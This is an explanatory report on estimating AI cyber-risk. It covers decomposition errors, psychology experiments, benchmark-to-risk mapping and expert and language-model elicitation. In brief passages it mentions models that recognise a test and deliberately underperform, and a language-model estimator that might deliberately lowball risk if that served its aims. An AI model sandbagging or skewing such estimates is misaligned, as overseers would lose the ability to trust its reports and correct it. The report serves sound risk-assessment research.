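A rough calculation shows when a model with many factors is likely to beat a direct guess at the total. Suppose each factor is typically wrong by a factor of 2, in either direction. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a multiplicative scale, their combined size grows with the square root of the number of factors. For nine factors:

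typical error = 2^√9 = 2³ = 8

If the errors are fully shared, every estimate is too high or every estimate is too low, and nothing cancels:

typical error = 2⁹ = 512

The nine-factor model is slightly better than a direct guess that is typically wrong by a factor of 10 if the model's errors are independent, but its typical error is about 50 times as large as the guess's if they are fully shared. Real errors probably lie in between. Correlation measures how far errors move together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are fully shared. With *n* factors, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, and a correlation of *r* between each pair of errors, the model is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√(n + n(n − 1)r).

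| Number of factors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 8 | 32 |
| 9 | 8 | 29 | 512 |
| 14 | 13 | 137 | 16,384 |

The model stops being more accurate than the direct guess at 11 factors if the errors are independent, and is already worse at four if they are fully shared. With nine factors, a correlation of only 0.03 between the errors removes the advantage. More accurate estimates would help, but with fully shared errors, each of the nine factors would have to be within about 30% of the truth for the model to match the direct guess.

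Shared errors are likely, for two reasons. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI system's abilities tend to rise together, so one that is good at writing malicious programs is probably also good at hiding them. An expert who underestimates the system at one stage is therefore likely to underestimate it at others. Murray and colleagues add that if testers fail to draw out everything a system can do, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will every estimate based on them. They expect the probability of this failure to matter more than any other quantity in the model.

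SaferAI's estimate of the number of ransomware gangs shows how much the range depends on whether errors in the parts are assumed to be correlated. The team started with about 700 groups and multiplied by the shares that have the right level of skill, attack small companies, both lock and steal data, and break in through software flaws. The result was about 10 gangs, with a range from 1 to 40. The team got the ends of that range by setting three of the shares all low or all high, as if their errors were fully correlated. If those errors were independent, the range would be closer to 2 to 20.

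The break-even calculation exaggerates the errors for steps that are likely to succeed. If an expert puts a step at 80%, the true figure can be at most a quarter higher. Some shared errors also cancel when assessors compare risk with and without AI. If they count twice as many gangs as exist in both cases, the percentage uplift stays the same, although the uplift in dollars doubles. The factors of 2 and 10 are assumptions too, and only experiments on human judgement can show how realistic they are.

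### Asking experts for the total

Assessors could avoid multiplying errors by asking experts directly how much damage a new AI system will cause in a year. One critic of SaferAI's method expects this to give better estimates, especially if the experts know more about the system than its scores on two benchmarks. The experts could then take account of whatever they think matters most, including how people respond. In SaferAI's models, doubling the chance that an attack succeeds doubles the harm. In reality, higher profits might attract twice as many attackers and quadruple the harm, or losses might push companies to improve their defences until the harm hardly rises. The critic would still ask experts to explain their reasoning, and would welcome rough models, but would not calculate the total mechanically from answers to narrow questions.

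Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that consensus on them was easier to reach. The critic thought consensus was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, the critic argued, they must disagree about how the answers fit together, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the structure themselves. Kryś answered that experts may also differ on the total because they are imagining different scenarios. In his experience, they interpret even narrow questions differently, but narrow questions make it easier to get everyone to answer the same thing. He accepted that different interpretations might be useful, because averaging over them could cover more of what might happen, but SaferAI had not tested this.

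Kryś also argued that a risk model should show where the risk comes from, so that defenders know what to protect and evaluators know what to test. A single total cannot show this, which is a strong reason to build a detailed model but not evidence that the detailed model's total is more accurate. Kryś was unsure whether the benefit of narrow questions remains once the team combines the answers, and he agreed that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static. The team could add links between factors, but he was not sure this would help if experts estimated the links poorly.

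SaferAI would like to compare the two methods but has so far lacked the time and money. The comparison would be useful even if neither figure were reliable. If the experts' estimate of the total is $2 billion and the model's estimate is $200 million, the assessor can ask what the experts included that the model lacks, such as another route of attack or a surge of new attackers.

Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the data could support much more detail, and suggested combining many weak sources of evidence to get at least the right order of magnitude. Simpler models may also give steadier results. Jackson and colleagues propose keeping several models with different levels of detail. Two models might disagree about annual damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, which is enough to choose a safeguard but not to decide whether the damage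 exceeds a legal limit. How finely to divide a scenario therefore depends partly on the decision. Comparing safeguards requires a model that includes the steps on which they act, while a coarse model with a cautious upper estimate may be better for enforcing a limit.

### Which cuts are worth making

A cut improves both credibility and tractability when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and each has its own evidence. For example, you can split attack frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. Records of active gangs help estimate the first, and the working time an attack takes helps estimate the second. This cut adds only one factor, and it lets an expert judge AI's effect on each number separately.

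Other cuts make the estimates more credible but the model harder to complete. If SaferAI split lateral movement into tricking employees and exploiting technical flaws, experts could judge AI's help with each method separately. But they would have more questions to answer, the team would need to know how often attackers use each method, and the model might leave out other methods. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much uncertainty about the step affects the result. A better estimate would help a lot if the step's chance of success could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, because the total could then vary threefold. If the plausible range is 85% to 95%, the experts' time would be better used on other steps.

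Splitting a step into parts that nobody has evidence about gives experts more to estimate and makes the result less reliable. For example, dividing a state's break-in into particular techniques would make the result depend on guesses about secret methods. Splitting a victim's decision to pay into its causes would not help now either, because the data show only whether victims paid. That split could become useful if insurers began to publish why their customers paid, because experts would then have evidence about each cause and could judge which ones AI might affect.

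## Whether breaking up a question improves the answer: the experiments

SaferAI has not yet compared its detailed models with experts' direct guesses at the total. Psychologists have made this kind of comparison since the 1970s, using questions whose answers they could look up. Splitting a question sometimes turned a very bad guess into a fairly good one, but it sometimes made a reasonable guess much worse.

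### Estimating large quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton business school. About half of them estimated quantities directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The rest answered smaller questions, and the researchers calculated the quantities from their answers. For the film, these students estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used and the share of the film that was colour.

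The researchers scored each answer by its error factor, which is how many times too high or too low it was. If the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both have an error factor of 5. In one group of 50 students, splitting the question cut the median error factor for American tobacco production from 18 to 7.4. It made no difference for the number of American families, where the median was already 1.3. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent in for a chewing-gum contest. Splitting it cut the median error factor from 831 to 148, a big improvement that still left the answer nearly useless. Across three groups of students and 13 comparisons, splitting did worse only once, by a tiny margin.

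The researchers had chosen the parts by looking for quantities that people know something about and that give the total by simple arithmetic. In a side test, 11 students who split two of the questions themselves did worse on both than 11 students who received ready-made parts, though the differences could have been due to chance.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected splitting a question to help when the quantity is both extreme and uncertain, because people tend to replace an extreme number with a more ordinary one. Estimates of deaths by cause show this tendency. In experiments that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe in *Facts vs. Fears*, people put American deaths from botulism at 183 a year, when the true figure was about two, and deaths from heart disease at about 24,000, when it was 738,000.

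MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and asked them ten questions, either directly or in parts. The table gives the average error factors.

| Quantity (American unless stated) | True value | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
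| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

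Splitting the question improved estimates for five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a typical improvement of three to four times. Only three of the five gains were large enough to rule out chance.

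The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can fail. People disagreed as much about each part as they did about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts compounded. The middle half of the direct estimates spanned a factor of 10, compared with about 140 for the estimates built from parts.

MacGregor and Armstrong suggest checking how uncertain people are about the total before splitting it, for example by looking at how widely their direct estimates vary. Their results show this check is unreliable. Direct estimates of bank failures varied more than those of car accidents, yet splitting doubled the error for bank failures and sharply reduced it for car accidents. The middle half of the direct estimates for car accidents lay between 100,000 and 1.5 million, so people agreed fairly closely on a figure that was far too low. The split estimates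 ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million, a wider range that included the true number. A quarter of the split estimates were still at least 20 times too low, so the error factor of 1.9 probably describes the group's average answer, in which high and low guesses cancel out.

These results weaken the argument that narrow questions are better because experts agree on them more easily. Experts can agree closely because they are all making the same mistake. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review by MacGregor, still recommends splitting up highly uncertain quantities, but warns that multiplying the parts is especially risky when their errors are correlated.

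### Conditional probabilities

An assessor can also split a probability by asking about it under different conditions. Suppose half of all companies have tested their backups, and a ransomware attack succeeds against 30% of those companies and 50% of the others. The overall chance of success is the weighted average:

P(success) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4

An expert who answers the same question twice will often give two different figures. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) developed a formula for how much of this random error remains after someone combines estimates of the parts, and compared the remaining error with the error in a direct answer.

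A simplified calculation shows what matters. Let *w* be the probability of the condition, and let *x* and *y* be the chances of success with and without it. If each judgement has a typical random error of *e*, and the errors are independent, then the combined estimate has a typical error of about

e × √(w² + (1 − w)² + (x − y)²)

If each judgement has an error of 10 percentage points, the combined error in the backup example is 10 × √(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04), or about 7 points. That is better than a direct answer with an error of 10 points, because the errors in the two chances of success partly cancel. But if 90% of companies have tested their backups, and attacks succeed against 10% of those companies and 90% of the rest, the combined error is about 12 points. One condition has nearly all the weight, so little cancels, and a mistake about how many companies have tested their backups has a large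 effect. The benefit also disappears if the expert makes the same error in both chances of success, which would raise the combined error in the first example to slightly more than 10 points.

In two experiments, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, asked graduate business students to estimate probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and by conditioning on a related event. They repeated the questionnaire to measure consistency, and measured accuracy with a score based on squared errors. Splitting the questions this way gave more consistent and more accurate answers than estimating directly.

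More conditions can cancel more error. With four equally likely conditions and similar chances of success under each, the typical error in the example would fall to about 5 points, if the expert could judge each narrower case as well as the broader ones. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how the number of conditions affects a forecast's precision. However, the calculation in an attack model mostly multiplies estimates for successive stages, so this evidence about averaging over conditions gives only limited support for such models.

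The Forecasting Research Institute has applied a related method called conditional trees to AI risk. Experts name near-term events that would change how likely they think a later outcome is, such as human extinction by 2100. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each event, and the probability of the outcome if the event does or doesn't happen. For example, a forecaster might give some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and put the chance of a later catastrophe at 5% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 1.8%.

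This shows which events are worth watching. In 2030 anyone can check whether the event happened, but the 5% and the 1% can't be checked in the same way. A conditional tree may therefore help forecasters find informative questions without making the final probability more accurate.

### Missing branches

Fault trees also split up a probability, by cause. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when causes are missing. They showed college students a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a version without three of the named branches. All the students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

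The students who saw a shortened tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", but they counted only a small part of them there, as the table shows. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share that "other" should have received | Share it received |
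|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The "should" figures come from people who saw the full tree and gave "other" only 6% to 8%. The two groups of students therefore noticed about 16% and 28% of what was missing, and the mechanics about 40%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to what was missing as ordinary people, but expertise seems to have helped somewhat, although only 13 mechanics saw the full tree for comparison.

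Students who saw a shortened tree attributed most of the removed branches' share of failures to the branches that remained. Those who saw the first shortened tree blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This result matters more for a risk estimate, because a model with missing routes could lower an expert's estimate of the total risk as well as distort each route's share. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance when it was split in two.

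An analyst who works from an incomplete list will therefore probably underestimate Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios. SaferAI assigns zero to unlisted causes, which is an even lower estimate.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible reasons for the effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that the tree includes everything important. The remedy depends on the reason, since a warning that the tree is incomplete would help people who trust it too much but do less for those who can't think of anything to add.

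### How a description changes a probability

Forgetting cannot explain every such error. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

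P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Describing an event in more detail, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support. Suppose an expert's support is 20 for "the attack succeeds" and 80 for "the attack fails", which gives a 20% chance of success. Listing three ways to succeed might raise the first number to 30 and the judged chance to 27%. Listing the ways defenders could stop the same attack might instead raise the second number to 120 and reduce the judged chance to 14%.

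Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors saw a list of two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The other half saw a list that also named three diagnoses from that category. They gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The longer list also cut the average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, from 31% to 16%.

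These doctors may simply have overlooked some diagnoses. The researchers then described a heart-attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death after discharge but within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The average answers added up to 164% instead of 100%. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain this, since every physician knows that a patient who survives the first year might live another five years or another twenty. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the outcomes that weren't mentioned.

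The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students in Toronto who were asked for a patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay gave an average of 78%, and those asked for the same patient's chance of dying during it gave 21%. These add up to 99%, so asking about an outcome does not by itself inflate its estimated probability. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail. Tversky and Koehler also found a smaller effect when people estimated frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar patients would survive, instead of the probability for one patient.

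Unpacking an event into examples doesn't always raise the probability people give it. If the examples are unusual, people may think of them instead of typical ones, and give the detailed description a lower probability than the plain one. An assessor therefore can't correct for the effect of unpacking by reducing every detailed estimate by a fixed percentage.

Uneven detail is a particular danger when estimating uplift. Suppose a team describes five ways AI could help an attacker break into a network, but describes the baseline only as "an attack without AI". Support theory predicts that experts will tend to overestimate the difference AI makes. The comparison will be fairer if the team also lists the methods attackers already use and the ways AI could help defenders.

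### What carries over to AI risk

Splitting worked best in these experiments for quantities that are large and very uncertain, and the annual damage from AI-assisted crime is both. However, splitting also requires parts that people can estimate better than the total. Some baseline factors, such as the number of active ransomware gangs, meet this condition. The effect of a new model on an attacker's chance of success may be as uncertain as the total uplift, in which case the question about Argentine immigrants is a closer comparison than the one about car accidents. The experiments therefore support splitting the baseline more than they support splitting the uplift.

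The experiments also combined the parts in a more reliable way than an attack model does. Dividing the population by the average family size gives the number of families almost by definition, so accurate estimates of the parts give an accurate total. An attack model can give the wrong total even when every part is right, for example if it omits a route of attack or ignores how defenders respond.

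Estimates of catastrophe often involve very small probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting a question to help with very small numbers too, but none of their ten questions had an answer below 3. If people overestimate rare catastrophes as they overestimated deaths from botulism, splitting could correct the error. It could also overcorrect, since multiplying many cautious probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

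Breaking up a question improved answers mainly among students answering general-knowledge questions, while the errors from missing branches and uneven descriptions also appeared among mechanics and doctors working in their own fields. AI risk assessors therefore have more reason to expect these errors from their experts than to expect the improvement.

The tests that found these errors don't need a true answer, so assessors can repeat them on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, which nobody can check against the true probability. A team could give half its experts a list of six routes to a harm plus "other", and the other half a list of only three of those routes plus "other". If the first group gives the three extra routes and "other" a combined 50%, and the second group gives "other" only 20%, the list has strongly influenced the estimates. The team would not know which figure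 is closer to the truth, but it would know that the uncertainty is at least as wide as the gap between them.

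## Putting numbers on the parts

Each factor in a risk model needs a value and a range around it, first for a world without AI and then for one in which attackers have an AI system of a given ability. Records supply many of the values without AI but almost none of the values with it, because the system is usually new or does not exist yet. Assessors therefore measure something they can observe, such as a test score, and ask experts what it implies for the factor. Such a measurement is called a key risk indicator.

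### What each kind of evidence can establish

Incident records show what attackers have done and how often they succeeded. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI took their baselines from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press. Many of the statistics cover the previous two or three years, which makes them suitable as a baseline because few criminals used AI for most of that time. The records are much less useful for measuring AI's contribution. Jackson and colleagues point out, for example, that public lists of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's role even when another source confirms it. Estimates of damage also vary widely between sources, and an incident involving an old model may reveal little about a new one.

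Benchmarks are cheap to run, but a score shows only that a capability exists, as Jackson and colleagues note. The score can also be too high if the answers were in the model's training data, or too low if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

In red-teaming, experts try to make a system do something harmful. One success proves that it can, but failures may only mean that the testers weren't good enough. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor could use this as partial evidence when estimating the chance that a criminal gets past the same filter, but that chance also depends on how many times the criminal tries. With ten independent attempts, the chance of getting past at least once would be 97%.

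A controlled uplift trial comes closest to measuring what the assessor wants to know. The organisers give an AI system to some participants but not others, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. Small trials can be inconclusive. If 5 of 50 people succeed without AI and 10 of 50 succeed with it, the success rate doubles, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. The participants are also volunteers doing a set task, while real criminals choose their own methods and face real defences. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift trials the most comprehensive options, but both are expensive, and the results apply only to the model tested, which a newer one will soon replace.

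Experts can estimate any factor, even one that nobody can measure, but they still need evidence to work from. Jackson and colleagues think experts are used heavily partly to make up for tests that don't capture realistic attacks, and warn that this can shift the uncertainty onto subjective judgement.

### From a test score to a factor

SaferAI uses records for the baseline, benchmarks for the AI system's ability, and experts to connect the two. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first tried this approach with one benchmark and one factor. The later cyber study extended it to whole attacks.

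Estimation starts from a baseline in which attackers may have AI, but none that can solve even the easiest benchmark task in the mapping. An outside expert reviews the figures for each scenario. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer had to assess, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and a small error would be harder to notice than a large one.

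Murray and colleagues then considered about two dozen benchmarks, looking for ones that the best models had not already solved, that other researchers trusted, and whose tasks resembled real attacks. The benchmarks also had to have a fixed scoring method and tasks that could be ranked by difficulty. Most did not meet these criteria, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system to mark the answers. The team chose Cybench and BountyBench, which have 40 tasks each. It generally used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system can trick people, so any estimate of how much AI helps with phishing has to be extrapolated from technical tasks.

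Next, the team ranked the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, it used the fastest human team's time on each puzzle. This is a rough guide, since a puzzle can take a long time because it is tedious, and the fastest team may not be typical. BountyBench has no such times, and the size of the reward for finding a flaw turned out to be a poor measure of difficulty. The team therefore had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by scoring each one, by estimating how long a person would take, by repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. It combined the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its place in each list and adds them up. As a check, a cybersecurity expert separately ranked some of the tasks.

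Asking about all 40 tasks would take too long, so the team picked five at regular intervals along the ranking, swapping some for their neighbours to cover more skills. For each of the five, experts imagine an AI system that succeeds at that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, but usually fails at harder ones. They consider what else such a system could probably do, then estimate the factor for attackers who have full use of it. This invented example shows what the answers might look like when the factor is the chance that a gang gets its malicious program to run.

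| Hardest task the AI system can solve | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None of the five (baseline) | 50% |
| Task 1 | 52% |
| Task 2 | 55% |
| Task 3 | 62% |
| Task 4 | 70% |
| Task 5 | 78% |

An assessor can now get a figure for a new model just by running the benchmark. If the hardest task the model can solve lies halfway between tasks 3 and 4, interpolation gives 66%. Developers can reuse the experts' work for later models.

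The table depends on some strong assumptions. Real models are uneven, and one that solves tasks 1, 2 and 4 but not task 3 has no obvious place in it. The figures also assume that every attacker in the scenario uses the AI system fully and that no safeguards hinder them. If only a quarter of gangs used a system that could solve task 5, the average chance of success would be 57%, not 78%. The 78% figure is still a useful warning of what could happen as criminals adopt the system, but it may overstate the harm in the first year.

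Assessors could estimate costs instead of probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose list of attack types SaferAI used, asked experts which steps take up at least 10% of an attack's total resources, then measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that costs may express uplift more simply. They chose probabilities because they are easier to combine into a total, whereas cost includes time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one unit.

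Experts can also connect a test result directly to the total risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that language models had reached several levels of capability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. This approach takes far fewer questions than SaferAI's, but it doesn't show where the extra risk comes from.

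### When a benchmark saturates

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all its tasks, and it then no longer distinguishes between them. Cybench scores rose quickly, from 12.5% of tasks solved by GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 20% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and 55% to 60% by Claude Sonnet 4.5 by October 2025. On BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 5%, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent running the o3 model, scored 12.5%.

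Murray and colleagues calculated the risk at two levels of AI ability. For the "state of the art" level, they combined the best scores as of October 2025, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, which came from two different systems. Models have improved so much since then that the best systems are now above this level. For the "saturated" level, they assumed an AI system that could solve even the hardest of the five tasks from each benchmark.

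The mapping can't distinguish between systems beyond its last row. In the example above, a system that can barely solve task 5 and a far more capable one would both get 78%. The resulting error is limited for a probability, which can't exceed 100%, but the number of attackers has no such limit. If the last row gives 20 gangs, a much stronger system might attract 25 or 200, and the benchmark score would be the same.

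Assessors can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the experts then have to make new estimates. SaferAI also wants benchmarks that researchers widely accept, which it judges partly by citations. Citations take time to accumulate, and models may saturate a benchmark before it becomes established. Jackson and colleagues welcome a move towards open-ended tests that are closer to real attacks, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI system to attack. Such tests may stay informative for longer, but it is harder to pick out a single "hardest task" from them.

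### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects its experts' estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The protocol is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, learn what the others think, and then revise their own. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run the protocol.

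Experts first work alone, giving four numbers for each question. Asked how many attacks a year a gang would make with a certain AI system, an expert might give a best guess of 30, a lowest plausible value of 15, a highest of 80, and 70% confidence in that range. Many people give too narrow a range when asked for one they are, say, 90% confident in. The protocol is meant to reduce this overconfidence by letting experts choose a range first and then decide how confident they are in it.

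The range shows how uncertain the expert is about an average, not how much individual cases vary. Ransoms might run from $10,000 to $10 million while an expert is fairly sure that the average is between $200,000 and $400,000. If some experts give the first range and others the second, their answers can't sensibly be combined, so the organisers have to make clear that they are asking about the average.

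The experts then meet to discuss their estimates and reasons. SaferAI had superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, run the meeting and question the experts' reasoning. The discussion can reveal that two people disagree about the facts, or that they understood the question differently. For example, an expert who assumed that victims do not monitor their networks at night might lower an estimate after hearing that most do. Everyone then answers again in private, without having to agree.

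Finally, the organisers combine the second-round answers. SaferAI gives every expert equal weight and fits a probability distribution to each answer, so that disagreement between experts adds to the uncertainty in the result.

### What nine experts produced

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study of ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine took part. Those who accepted may have had more time than those who declined, or stronger views about AI. With only nine people, one unusual answer can change the result a great deal. If eight experts expect 15 gangs and the ninth expects 150, the average is 30, twice what the other eight expect.

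Each expert made 50 estimates in each round. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. They reasoned that experts should be less certain if they know that equally well-informed colleagues disagree. For each expert, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. A value of 1 means the expert's ranges were always wider for answers further from the average, and 0 means there was no such pattern. The experts' values ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

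Some experts therefore adjusted their ranges much as the team expected, while others hardly adjusted them. These values don't measure accuracy. An expert with inside knowledge might be right to give a narrow range far from the average, but would still get a low value. All nine experts could also be wrong in the same direction.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Part of this difference may be due to the fact that probabilities can't exceed 100%. Experts may also not know how many people would take up crime if AI made it easier, and they couldn't learn this even from a perfect test of the AI system's technical skill.

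Two sets of answers stood out. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability. This expert may have been tired, or may have thought that the easiest task already implied all the help AI could give with that factor.

Estimates also rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors it is used to estimate, or its five tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty, in which case part of the apparent effect of AI comes from the choice of tasks.

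### Language models as estimators

The nine cyber models need thousands of estimates, far more than SaferAI could get from its experts. So the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts, such as the leader of a team that stages mock attacks on large companies. For each estimate, the language model first identifies the skills the benchmark task requires. It then proposes a range, checks the range for over- or underconfidence, considers what the figure would mean in practice, and gives a final answer. In an initial trial, a second round of estimates made little difference, so the team used only one.

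For ransomware against small companies, the team could compare these answers with those of the nine experts. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than theirs. These gaps compound when the risk model multiplies its factors. If the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the harm per attack were all 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower.

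Nobody knows the true figures, so the lower ones may be right. The language model rated an AI system able to solve every Cybench puzzle as less helpful in real attacks than the experts did, because the puzzles come from hacking competitions. In an earlier test with two groups of human experts, its estimates closely followed those of one group, and SaferAI describes them as consistent with the more conservative experts. Agreement with human experts is therefore an ambiguous standard when the experts disagree with each other.

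In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue for using language models this way. The models have learned from a large amount of technical literature and many threat reports, they can work from the same evidence as human experts, and people can inspect and challenge their reasoning. They are also cheap enough to use widely. If a benchmark saturates, an assessor could produce a new mapping in days instead of waiting weeks for a panel.

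When Murray and colleagues gave SaferAI's estimator the scores of the same AI systems on Cybench and BountyBench, the two sets of uplift estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The estimates were less consistent across tasks. For some factors, the estimator gave a smaller uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although its instructions stated that the AI system could solve both. Its estimates may have reflected the tasks' difficulty better than SaferAI's ranking did, or it may have given too much weight to how relevant each task looked. The human experts saw all five tasks at once, which made it easier for them to give higher estimates for harder tasks.

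The five simulated experts also disagreed less than the nine real ones. They are all the same language model with different instructions, so they probably share many errors, though their agreement could be genuine. Treating their answers as five independent opinions would make the estimate look more certain than it is. Jackson and colleagues cite a finding by Selby and colleagues that language models favour subjects common in their training data and that different models give inconsistent answers.

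Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimator uses the same kind of technology as the systems whose risk it estimates. A language model that underestimates what such systems can do would make them look safer than they are. It might do this by mistake, or deliberately if it became capable enough to understand what the estimates were for and a low one served its aims. Using another company's model would help less if both models had learned from similar data. Policymakers may also trust a machine's judgement less than a human expert's, even if the machine forecasts better.

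A human expert checked all the language model's uplift estimates for implausible values. This should catch absurd figures, but people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, so a reviewer may accept an estimate they would not have made on their own. Assessors could ask the reviewer to estimate a random sample of factors before seeing the model's answers. This would cost much less than a full panel and would show where the reviewer and the model differ.

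SaferAI's results give more support for using language models to estimate probabilities than quantities. Even for probabilities, the comparison with experts covers only one of the nine risk models. Much less is public about how states attack than about ransomware, so a language model that matches experts on ransomware could do much worse on espionage.

### Estimating in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues ask for less precision. Their assessors place each outcome in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The severity bands cover harms including deaths, economic damage and environmental damage.

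| Severity | Deaths, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad crash involving several cars |
| Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| Severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The highest likelihood band covers probabilities from 10% to 100% over the period of the assessment, the next covers 1% to 10%, and so on down to one in 100 million. A separate band covers practically impossible events, with probabilities below one in a trillion. The published table has no band between these two ranges, where a one-in-a-billion event would fall. A grid converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

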